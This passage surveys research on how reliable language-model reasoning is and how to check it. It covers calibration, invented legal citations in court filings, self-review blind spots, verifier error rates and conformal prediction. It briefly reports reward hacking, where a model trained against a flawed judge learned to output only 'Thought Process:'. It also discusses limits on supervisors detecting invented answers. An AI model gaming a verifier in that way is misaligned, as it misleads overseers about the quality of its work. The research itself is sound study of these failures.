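There could be three people, with Mia staying and the other two swapping, or four, with Mia and someone else staying and the other two swapping. A model that answers "three" has broken no rule, and rechecking its work against the conditions will never reveal a fault. Its answer could still be wrong, because the conditions don't specify whether anyone besides Mia stayed.

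Shi and colleagues prove that, when the constraints are true of the real structure, every internally correct completion is predictively correct if and only if there is exactly one admissible completion, again ignoring names. With a limit of three people instead of four, "three" would be the only possible answer, so any answer that met the conditions would be right. When several completions are admissible, the question doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between them, and a careful model would give them all or point this out.

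This part of the work is purely theoretical. The experiments used only problems with a single admissible completion, where the constraints ruled out the simplest way of filling in the structure. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together succeeded in 159 of 162 attempts on the main set. The experiments did not measure how often such models settle on one of several admissible answers without mentioning the others.

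### Confidence before and after solving

Comparing mathematics with logic requires measuring confidence in the same way in both. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) did this for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 500 questions from a mathematics forum, 400 logic puzzles in ordinary language and 750 trivia questions. Before attempting each problem, the model estimated its chance of solving it. It then worked through the problem step by step. Finally, given the question and its own answer, it estimated the chance that the answer was right.

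| Model and subject | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.66 → 0.70 |

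Solving the problem improved GPT-5.4's calibration in both mathematics and logic. It improved Claude's calibration in mathematics but made it clearly worse on logic puzzles, which Kale attributes to long reasoning creating false certainty. The calibration changes in mathematics are less certain than those in logic, because the 95% confidence intervals before and after solving overlap for both models. However, Claude clearly improved at ranking right answers above wrong ones in mathematics, going from chance level to 0.79.

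The length limit may also explain Claude's result in logic. Kale capped each response at 450 tokens, which is short for a hard puzzle. Some solutions may have broken off before the end, leaving Claude to judge unfinished work.

The contrast may also come from how hard the questions were rather than from their subjects. Kale doesn't report accuracy for each subject, and the same change in confidence can help or harm calibration depending on accuracy. Suppose a model's confidence rises from 70% to 80% once it has an answer. If 90% of its answers are right, its calibration error falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If only 40% are right, the error rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Claude's opposite results could therefore arise because the puzzles were harder for it than the mathematics questions. However, a uniform rise in confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, so it cannot explain Claude's better ranking in mathematics.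 Difficulty alone also doesn't explain why the two models moved in opposite directions on the same puzzles, though their accuracy may have differed there too.

Results on easier mathematics support the idea that difficulty plays a role. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including 50 calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. In one, the model must multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result to the nearest whole number. The square root of 867 is 29.4448…, so the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. Rounding too early, to 29.445, changes the digit to 5 and the answer to 107.

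These calculations were easy for nearly all the models, which were well calibrated on them. Since this is still mathematics, the subject alone can't explain the large calibration errors in Kale's study. The comparison is loose, because the questions, the answer format and most of the models differ. The test has no category for formal logic, and its other questions cover spatial reasoning, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could not know.

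Across all four categories, accuracy and calibration often diverged:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse, despite answering two thirds of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, and unlike most of the models, it was also inaccurate and badly calibrated on the calculations.

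Kale's figures show that solving a problem can make a model's confidence less reliable, but they don't show that logic is the cause. To separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty, a study would have to compare mathematics and logic questions that the same model answers correctly equally often, and give the model enough room to finish its reasoning.

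## Legal argument

The premises of a legal argument are statements about what legislatures and courts have decided. A model can get these wrong in an otherwise well-formed argument, and a proof checker wouldn't catch the error because it works only from the premises it receives. Lawyers commonly set out an argument in four parts: the issue, the rule, the application of the rule to the facts, and the conclusion. A model can fill in all four, with correctly formatted citations, even when the law doesn't support the conclusion.

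### The points at which a legal answer can fail

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that evaluators should examine every claim that could change what a user does. For each one, they should ask whether a legal authority (a statute, court decision or other source of law) supports the claim in the user's situation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the citation errors found in American court filings into types. Together, the two accounts give six conditions for a correct answer:

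- **The authority exists.** In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up.
- **The quotation is accurate.** The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two* quoted a sentence from a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it.
- **The authority supports the claim.** A lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a requirement in defamation cases that the decision does not discuss.
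- **It is still good law.** A later court may have overruled the decision, or the legislature may have amended the statute.
- **It applies in this jurisdiction.** A Californian trial order does not control a housing dispute in British Columbia.
- **The rule fits the facts.** A rule can meet all the other conditions and still not govern the user's case.

Taranukhin and Shwartz illustrate the last condition with a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model that answers yes can cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which is real and current and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the cited rule does not support the answer for this user. A user who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal they could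 still file.

Correcting one error in a legal brief can leave another. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledged using an AI tool to revise a brief without verifying its citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

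### One memo with three different mistakes

The following memo is invented, as are the state of Arden and its laws. A tenant named Reed moved out on 1 March but did not give the landlord a forwarding address until 20 March. The landlord returned Reed's deposit on 10 April. Section 12 of Arden's Housing Code gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit, counted from the day the tenant moves out or the day the tenant provides a forwarding address, whichever is later.

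| Part | Correct memo | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Was the deposit late? | Was the deposit late? | Was the deposit late? | Was the deposit late? |
| Rule | Section 12: 30 days from the later date | *Dunn v. Pell*: 30 days from moving out | *Hale v. Orr*: 30 days from moving out | Section 12: 30 days from the later date |
| Application | 20 March + 30 days = 19 April | 1 March + 30 days = 31 March | 1 March + 30 days = 31 March | 1 March + 30 days = 31 March |
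| Conclusion | On time | Ten days late | Ten days late | Ten days late |

Version A fails because no court ever decided *Dunn v. Pell*. Version B cites *Hale v. Orr*, in which Arden's highest court did start the 30 days when the tenant moved out, but the legislature has since rewritten section 12. Version C states the current rule correctly but counts from the wrong date.

Versions A and B are valid arguments with a false premise, while version C is invalid. A search for the cited authority would expose the error in version A but not the errors in B or C. A reader could catch the error in B only by knowing what happened to the law after the decision, and the error in C only by comparing the rule with the facts.

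All three versions reach the same conclusion. If a model wrote them in three separate attempts, the matching answers would make it seem reliable, even though each attempt went wrong in a different way.

### How often models invent citations

Early chatbots often failed to meet the first condition. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues tested general-purpose models on questions about court cases. In one task, they gave the model a case's citation and year and asked for the main holding, the point of law the case decided. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time.

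Dahl and colleagues detected errors in the task about holdings by comparing two of a model's outputs, which misses errors that appear in both. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers against Westlaw, a subscription legal database, and confirmed only 42 as correct.

To see whether newer models do better, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or the case name and the reference belonged to different cases.

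The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

Even a low rate of invented citations can affect many documents. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which are harder to check.

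These rates understate the problem because they leave out real cases that a model cites for points they do not support. They also don't cover any model newer than GPT-5.1, which is about a year behind the leading models of late 2026. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the result depends on how much of the law the checking database covers, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

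### Research tools that look up the law

Commercial legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model real legal documents to work from. LexisNexis advertised that its tool, Lexis+ AI, delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested this tool and two from Thomson Reuters (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), with GPT-4 for comparison. The study was preregistered, meaning that its plan was recorded in advance. The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

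In such studies, a hallucination can be a false statement or a statement that its cited source doesn't support. A vendor could therefore be right that every linked case exists even if many of the answers are wrong. Retrieval mainly helps with the first of the six conditions. The search may return a document that is on the right topic but doesn't settle the question, or it may return the right rule, which the model may then overstate, as in the 30-day appeal example.

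Magesh and colleagues tested 2024 products, so the rates may be different now, but the problem has not disappeared. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions an October 2026 case in which someone who had written several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Newer research also covers weaknesses that checking citations would miss. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests that Harvey, a legal AI company, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Such briefs cite real cases and can read like ordinary legal writing.

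### Invented authorities in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions about AI-generated errors in court documents. He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

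Some of the errors got past the judge or arbitrator deciding the case. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. The State*. Charlotin lists two invented and two misrepresented decisions in that case and attributes them to both a prosecutor and a judge. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

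Charlotin's entries also list products made for lawyers. In *Chaney v. Transdev*, a lawyer's filing cited three invented cases, and the entry lists the tool as LexisNexis's Protégé. The entry for *Hill v. Workday* lists CoCounsel, one invented case and one misrepresented case. These entries record which tool the filer reportedly used but don't establish how the errors arose.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth quarter so far. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

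The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often finds decisions months after courts issue them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Of the current 2,334 cases, 1,390 are from the four quarters of 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026, and the totals for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

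The database also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, since nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors courts overlook. Courts can easily establish that a cited case doesn't exist, but they may not notice a subtle misreading of a real one. Fewer new entries could therefore mean that filings have improved, that lawyers check more carefully or that the remaining errors are harder to spot.

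### Confidence on legal questions

If a model were less confident when it got the law wrong, users could tell which answers to check. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* They used RMCB, a collection of 347,496 reasoning traces from six open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, medicine, finance, law and general reasoning.

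The researchers compared more than ten methods of estimating whether an answer is right. They trained the estimators on up to 10,000 questions per model and tested them on other data sets with almost 52,000 questions. Of these, 21,167 came from LegalBench, a collection of short legal tasks. The best method, a text classifier applied to the whole trace, had an average AUROC of only 0.672 across all models and subjects. Prompting the models to rate their own confidence on a ten-level scale, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", gave an average of 0.603.

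The next table compares results on LegalBench and the MATH competition problems for the two smallest models, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning and Qwen3-8B. It includes stated confidence, a classifier that uses token probabilities (TLCC-LSTM) and one that uses the hidden states from successive parts of the trace (GNN-SB-GraphSAGE). Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the expected calibration error.

| Method | Phi-4, LegalBench | Phi-4, MATH | Qwen3, LegalBench | Qwen3, MATH |
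|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 / 0.273 | 0.619 / 0.225 | 0.506 / 0.168 | 0.596 / 0.111 |
| Token probabilities | 0.557 / 0.079 | 0.689 / 0.072 | 0.598 / 0.116 | 0.599 / 0.079 |
| Hidden states | 0.553 / 0.085 | 0.722 / 0.092 | 0.608 / 0.196 | 0.683 / 0.027 |

On the legal questions, both models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities and the hidden-state classifier did somewhat better. The methods did not always do worse on law than on mathematics. Token probabilities ranked Qwen3-8B's answers equally well in both subjects, and the classifier was slightly better calibrated on Phi-4's legal answers than on its mathematical ones.

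Part of the difference arises because the LegalBench questions were harder for both models. Phi-4 answered 47% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the MATH questions, and Qwen3-8B answered 68% and 94%. Most of the LegalBench questions have only two possible answers, so lucky guesses limit how well any signal can perform, as they did on GPQA-Diamond. Phi-4's accuracy was no better than a coin toss would achieve on yes-or-no questions, so an AUROC near 0.5 is unsurprising.

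If Qwen3-8B knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy implies that it knew about 35% of them. A signal that perfectly separated the answers it knew from its guesses would then have an AUROC of about 0.76. The highest AUROC for Qwen3-8B on LegalBench was 0.615, from a version of the text classifier, so guessing alone does not explain the poor results.

The overall average of 0.672 also needs some caution because one of the six models, Magistral Small, got only 4% of the MATH problems right. That is implausibly low for a model of its kind, and may be due to the 4,096-token response limit or to answers the grader could not use.

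RMCB also contains less legal argument than its size suggests. Questions about citizenship law make up 44% of the LegalBench items, and another 21% ask whether an online post is about housing problems. Neither kind requires a model to find authorities and apply them, as in the Reed memo. Models were overconfident on law-school admission questions and their traces contained flaws, but those questions are logic puzzles, so they don't test this skill either. The evidence therefore shows that confidence is a weak guide for fairly small models on short legal questions, but not how well the leading models of late 2026 can judge their own legal memos.

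### Questions without a single right answer

All of these calibration figures rest on the assumption that each question has one right answer. In law, courts sometimes disagree about how to read a statute, and sometimes no court with authority over the matter has ruled. Two competent lawyers can then reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

A model's calibration score on unsettled legal questions depends on how the test's makers dealt with disagreement among experts. Suppose that 60% of experts favour the tenant on each of 100 questions, and that a model always answers "tenant" with 60% confidence. If the answer key records the majority view, every answer counts as right, and the model is underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.40. A model that gave the same answers with 100% confidence would have an error of zero. But if the key for each question comes from one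 expert chosen at random, about 60 of the answers count as right. The first model is then almost perfectly calibrated, and the second has an error of about 0.40.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose labelling such claims "unsettled" and keeping the experts' disagreement in the test data. A model would get credit for pointing out the conflict and lose credit for presenting one side as settled law. It could still argue for a change in the law, as long as it described the current law accurately, marked the change as an argument and disclosed the authorities against it. By this standard, an argument can be well supported and still lose in court.

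To try out their labels, they wrote three answers to each of six legal questions and labeled 42 pairs of claims and authorities by hand. The exercise shows that annotators can apply the labels, but it doesn't show how often models fail, because the answers did not come from real models.

One of the three answers to each question was a broad refusal or general disclaimer. It contained no unsupported claims, but it left out information that the law supported. If Reed's file omitted the date of the forwarding address, the model would lack sufficient context to say whether the landlord was late, but it could still explain the 30-day rule and ask for the date.

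## Checks made by the model itself or by another model

Finding the mistake in version C of the Reed memo takes only a reader who compares the rule with the facts, and a language model can be that reader. Developers build verification layers, or checks on an answer during or after the reasoning, from language models in several ways:

- **Self-review.** The model rereads the question and its own answer, then confirms or revises the answer.
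- **Voting.** The model answers the question several times from scratch, and the software returns the most common answer. This cannot remove self-consistent errors, which win the vote.
- **Step scoring.** A process reward model, trained for the purpose, judges each step of the reasoning.
- **Answer scoring.** A verifier reads the whole solution and gives one verdict.
- **Cross-model checking.** A different model looks for errors.

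### The arithmetic of a check

The value of a check depends on two rates: the share t of right answers that it accepts, and the share f of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-accept rate). If a share s of all answers is right, then

share right among accepted answers = s · t ÷ (s · t + (1 − s) · f)

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an independent verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right. A second verifier, which tends to make the same mistakes as the model, also accepts 95% of the right answers but accepts 80% of the wrong ones. It accepts 760 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so only about 83% of the accepted answers are right. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the improvement over the model's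 original accuracy, here 80%, "verifier gain". The gain is 15 percentage points with the independent verifier and less than three with the second.

The formula does not include the verifier's confidence. A verifier that makes the same mistake of multiplying ten tablets by eight hours may give "Thursday at 4 p.m." a 99% chance of being right, but its approval is almost no evidence for the answer, because it would approve that mistake every time.

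Repeating a check has the same limitation. A further check with the same rates and independent errors would raise the share of right answers from 95% to 98.9%. If it accepted the same 40 wrong answers again, the share would stay at 95%. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes the cases in between. The wrong answers that pass one check are disproportionately those the verifier is prone to accept, so each further check removes fewer of them. In one simulated example, half the answers are right and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. After five checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be right if the checks were independent, but 95.3% would be right if verdicts on the same wrong answer had a correlation of 0.3.

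If the verifier always misses a share b of the errors, no number of checks can raise the share of right answers above s ÷ (s + (1 − s) · b), where s is the share that were right at the start. With s = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the ceiling is 97.6%. Han therefore advises changing the kind of check instead of adding more of the same.

### Why self-review inherits mistakes

A model asked to check an answer often solves the problem again and compares the results. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this behavior in its case studies. On hard problems, in 39.1% of the cases where verifiers wrongly rejected a right answer, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake. When a model checks its own answer, its new solution is likely to repeat the original mistake, so the two solutions agree and the wrong answer passes.

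Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it also matters who appears to have made the error. Tsui inserted the same wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

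If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary instruction data, the typical example contains no correction words such as "Wait", while typical examples in two collections of reasoning traces contain 30 and 170 of them. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced the other models' blind spot by 89.3%. But Kim and colleagues' experiment showed that adding "Wait" does not always help.

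The 64.5% figure comes from inserted errors, many of which the models knew how to fix. Han cites it as the share of its own errors that a model misses, but it doesn't measure that. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most natural errors therefore went uncorrected, whether they seemed to be the model's or the user's.

Reasoning models review their work without being asked, but they seldom change a wrong answer to a right one. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight such models wrote after their first candidate answer. Most of these reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected it.

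Another review can add little when a model has already checked its work while answering. Lu and colleagues had 21 open-weight models check their own and one another's answers on nine tests, and self-review brought the smallest gains. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from self-review, and they were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a related model had written. The Qwen3 models already checked themselves in 96% of their answers, and the DeepSeek models did so in 73%.

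### Training a model to check itself

The best results for self-verification come from a model trained specifically to do it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a model that had the usual weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained it in three stages:

1. Mathematicians graded proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to match their grades.
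2. A "meta-verifier" learned to judge whether the flaws that the verifier reported were real. Without it, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right grade for invented reasons.
3. The proof-writing model learned to follow each proof with its own assessment.

For a response in the required format, the reward in the last stage was

reward = 0.76 · (grade of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-grade · quality of the assessment)

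A model that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 by admitting it, but gets nothing for calling the proof perfect.

On the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones to fix the flaws it had found, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded the final proofs. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and in the other proofs the model had usually identified real flaws.

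The same model wrote the proofs and made all 64 checks, so the checks could all have missed the same flaw. But the model had learned to check proofs from human experts' grades, an outside standard that ordinary self-review lacks.

### Error rates of verifiers and step scorers

A process reward model needs training examples with a label for each step. Yang and colleagues describe a way to produce these labels automatically. A model continues from a step several times, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the known right answer. If one of eight continuations after "10 × 8 = 80 hours" catches the miscount, that step gets 0.125. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that such labels measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is right. A false step that the model usually recovers from would get a high label.

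Pandit and colleagues had experts mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad-level problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 37.3 out of 100 at finding the first error in these solutions, compared with 78.3 on the older ProcessBench solutions.

The table combines their results with two from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. The rates in the last three rows are calculated from Pandit and colleagues' published averages. The final column applies the formula above, assuming 80% of the answers or steps are right.

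| Verifier and material | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, artificially altered answers | 61% | 2% | 99% |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 84% | 34% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, proof steps | 88% | 21% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, proof steps | 98% | 56% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, proof steps | 98% | 90% | 81% |

The weaker verifiers of proof steps failed mainly by approving nearly everything. AceMath-7B-RM is much stricter, but it rejects 39% of correct answers. False alarms also add up when a verifier has to approve every step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou calculate that a verifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of correct steps will pass a correct 60-step proof 94% of the time. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it will pass the proof only 55% of the time.

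A verifier's false-accept rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The 80% in the worked example is therefore realistic. Nearly all the verifiers they tested accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models. Weak models' solutions often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to reason consistently from an early mistake, as in the multiplication with one wrong carry.

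Training can make a verifier stricter without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on human-graded proofs. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were right rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested the model on solutions with numerical answers, half of which were right. Judging from the paper's figures, it accepted 67% of right solutions and 44% of wrong ones before training, and 17% and 10% afterward. The share of accepted solutions that were right barely changed, from 60% to 63%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to spot poor style, such as missing justifications, more than faulty mathematics.

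Using a verifier as a training reward creates another problem, because the model can learn to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that approved answers consisting only of a typical opening phrase. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### How independent are different models?

Lu and colleagues found that gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family, and smaller when the two models' answers were more similar. But even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Two of the best models may therefore share more errors than expected.

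If n judges are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because the majority vote diluted that judge's verdicts with weaker, redundant ones.

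Sometimes every model in a panel misses the same error. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models check academic references, and two of them missed the same 30 invented entries. The study suggests looking such entries up in a database.

Authorship labels can also bias judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Without labels, they showed no robust preference for their own work, so hiding the author's name is an easy precaution. It would not remove blind spots that come from similar training. A proof grader based on o3, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), made the most errors on o3's own proofs, misgrading 28.9% of them.

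### Answering only above a threshold

A system can also withhold an answer unless a score, such as the verifier's or the model's own confidence, passes a threshold. Developers test the system on questions with known answers and choose the lowest threshold at which the answers it gives are accurate enough. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but also fewer answers. Training that rewards calibration can improve the scores, but if a wrong answer scores as high as the right ones, no threshold can remove it without removing them too.

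Conformal prediction adds a formal guarantee. In its basic form, it returns a set of answers instead of one:

1. Take n calibration questions with known answers. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right answer.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

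With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives the three candidate times in the tablet problem probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the set contains all three.

The set is guaranteed to include the right answer at least 90% of the time if the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable. Questions are exchangeable when every order of them is equally likely, as when they are drawn at random from the same source. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated.

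However, the 90% is an average over questions. When the model gives "Thursday at 4 p.m." a probability of 0.97 after the miscount, the set contains only that wrong answer. The guarantee would still hold if this happened on every tablet problem, as long as such problems were rare enough.

The guarantee can fail when new questions or answers differ from the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from an answer. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the new answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of accurate answers could fall below the target. Some scoring methods held up better but let far less through. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) warns that the guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the procedure that produces the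 scores changes.

Some methods adapt to a changing mix of questions, but they make assumptions of their own. One method in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) has a proven guarantee only if a classifier can reliably estimate which group each question belongs to.

### What text alone can reveal

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and abstains if it does not.

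In their Theorem 1, the model receives only the question, so its response probabilities are the same in both worlds. It therefore cannot give the right answer more than half the time in one and abstain more than half the time in the other. In Theorem 2, the model can look up documents, but the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking an invented answer would exceed that limit in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward in each, so training cannot teach the model when to abstain. Adding judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on.

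The proofs are correct, but their assumptions cover fewer cases than the general claim does. Theorem 1 applies only if one fixed model must be honest in both worlds. A real model needs to be honest only in the actual world, and its training data come from that world, so it may have learned whether the study exists. Theorem 2 covers only answers that take too much work to check. A supervisor can check the tablet problem from the text alone, because the question contains everything needed, and DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier found flaws in proofs the same way. Mason and Anand also exclude judges that reread the original answer, although many verification layers do reread it.

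The experiments used 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The unanswerable questions were designed to make models invent answers, which may explain why the AUROC was lower than in most other studies.

Mason and Anand then compared ways of choosing which 30% of answers to check. With no checking, accuracy was 75.8%. Checking a random 30% would have raised it to about 83% if every error found were corrected. Choosing by answer length gave 87.6%, so the text contained a useful signal. Choosing by token entropy, which requires access to the model's probabilities, gave 90.2%.

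They argue that ordinary training cannot change entropy without affecting correctness, but leave open whether deliberate manipulation could. In the earlier experiments that rewarded certainty, however, certainty rose while accuracy collapsed. Entropy was also misleading for citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones because a model can easily write something in the usual format. For those questions, Mason and Anand instead looked up whether the cited source exists, which raised overall accuracy to 91.8%.

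## Checks made by programs, proof assistants, sources and records

Looking up a citation, running a program, checking a formal proof and reading the records of a system that an agent has changed all bring in evidence that did not come from a language model. Each of these checks settles only one narrow question.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass certifies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | A program | The calculation has this result | Whether it is the right calculation for the problem |
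| Logic solver | Premises and a conclusion in symbols | The conclusion follows | Whether the symbols match the original wording, and whether the premises are true |
| Proof assistant | A formal statement and its proof | Every inference is valid | Whether the statement means what people think it means |
| Citation lookup | A reference | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
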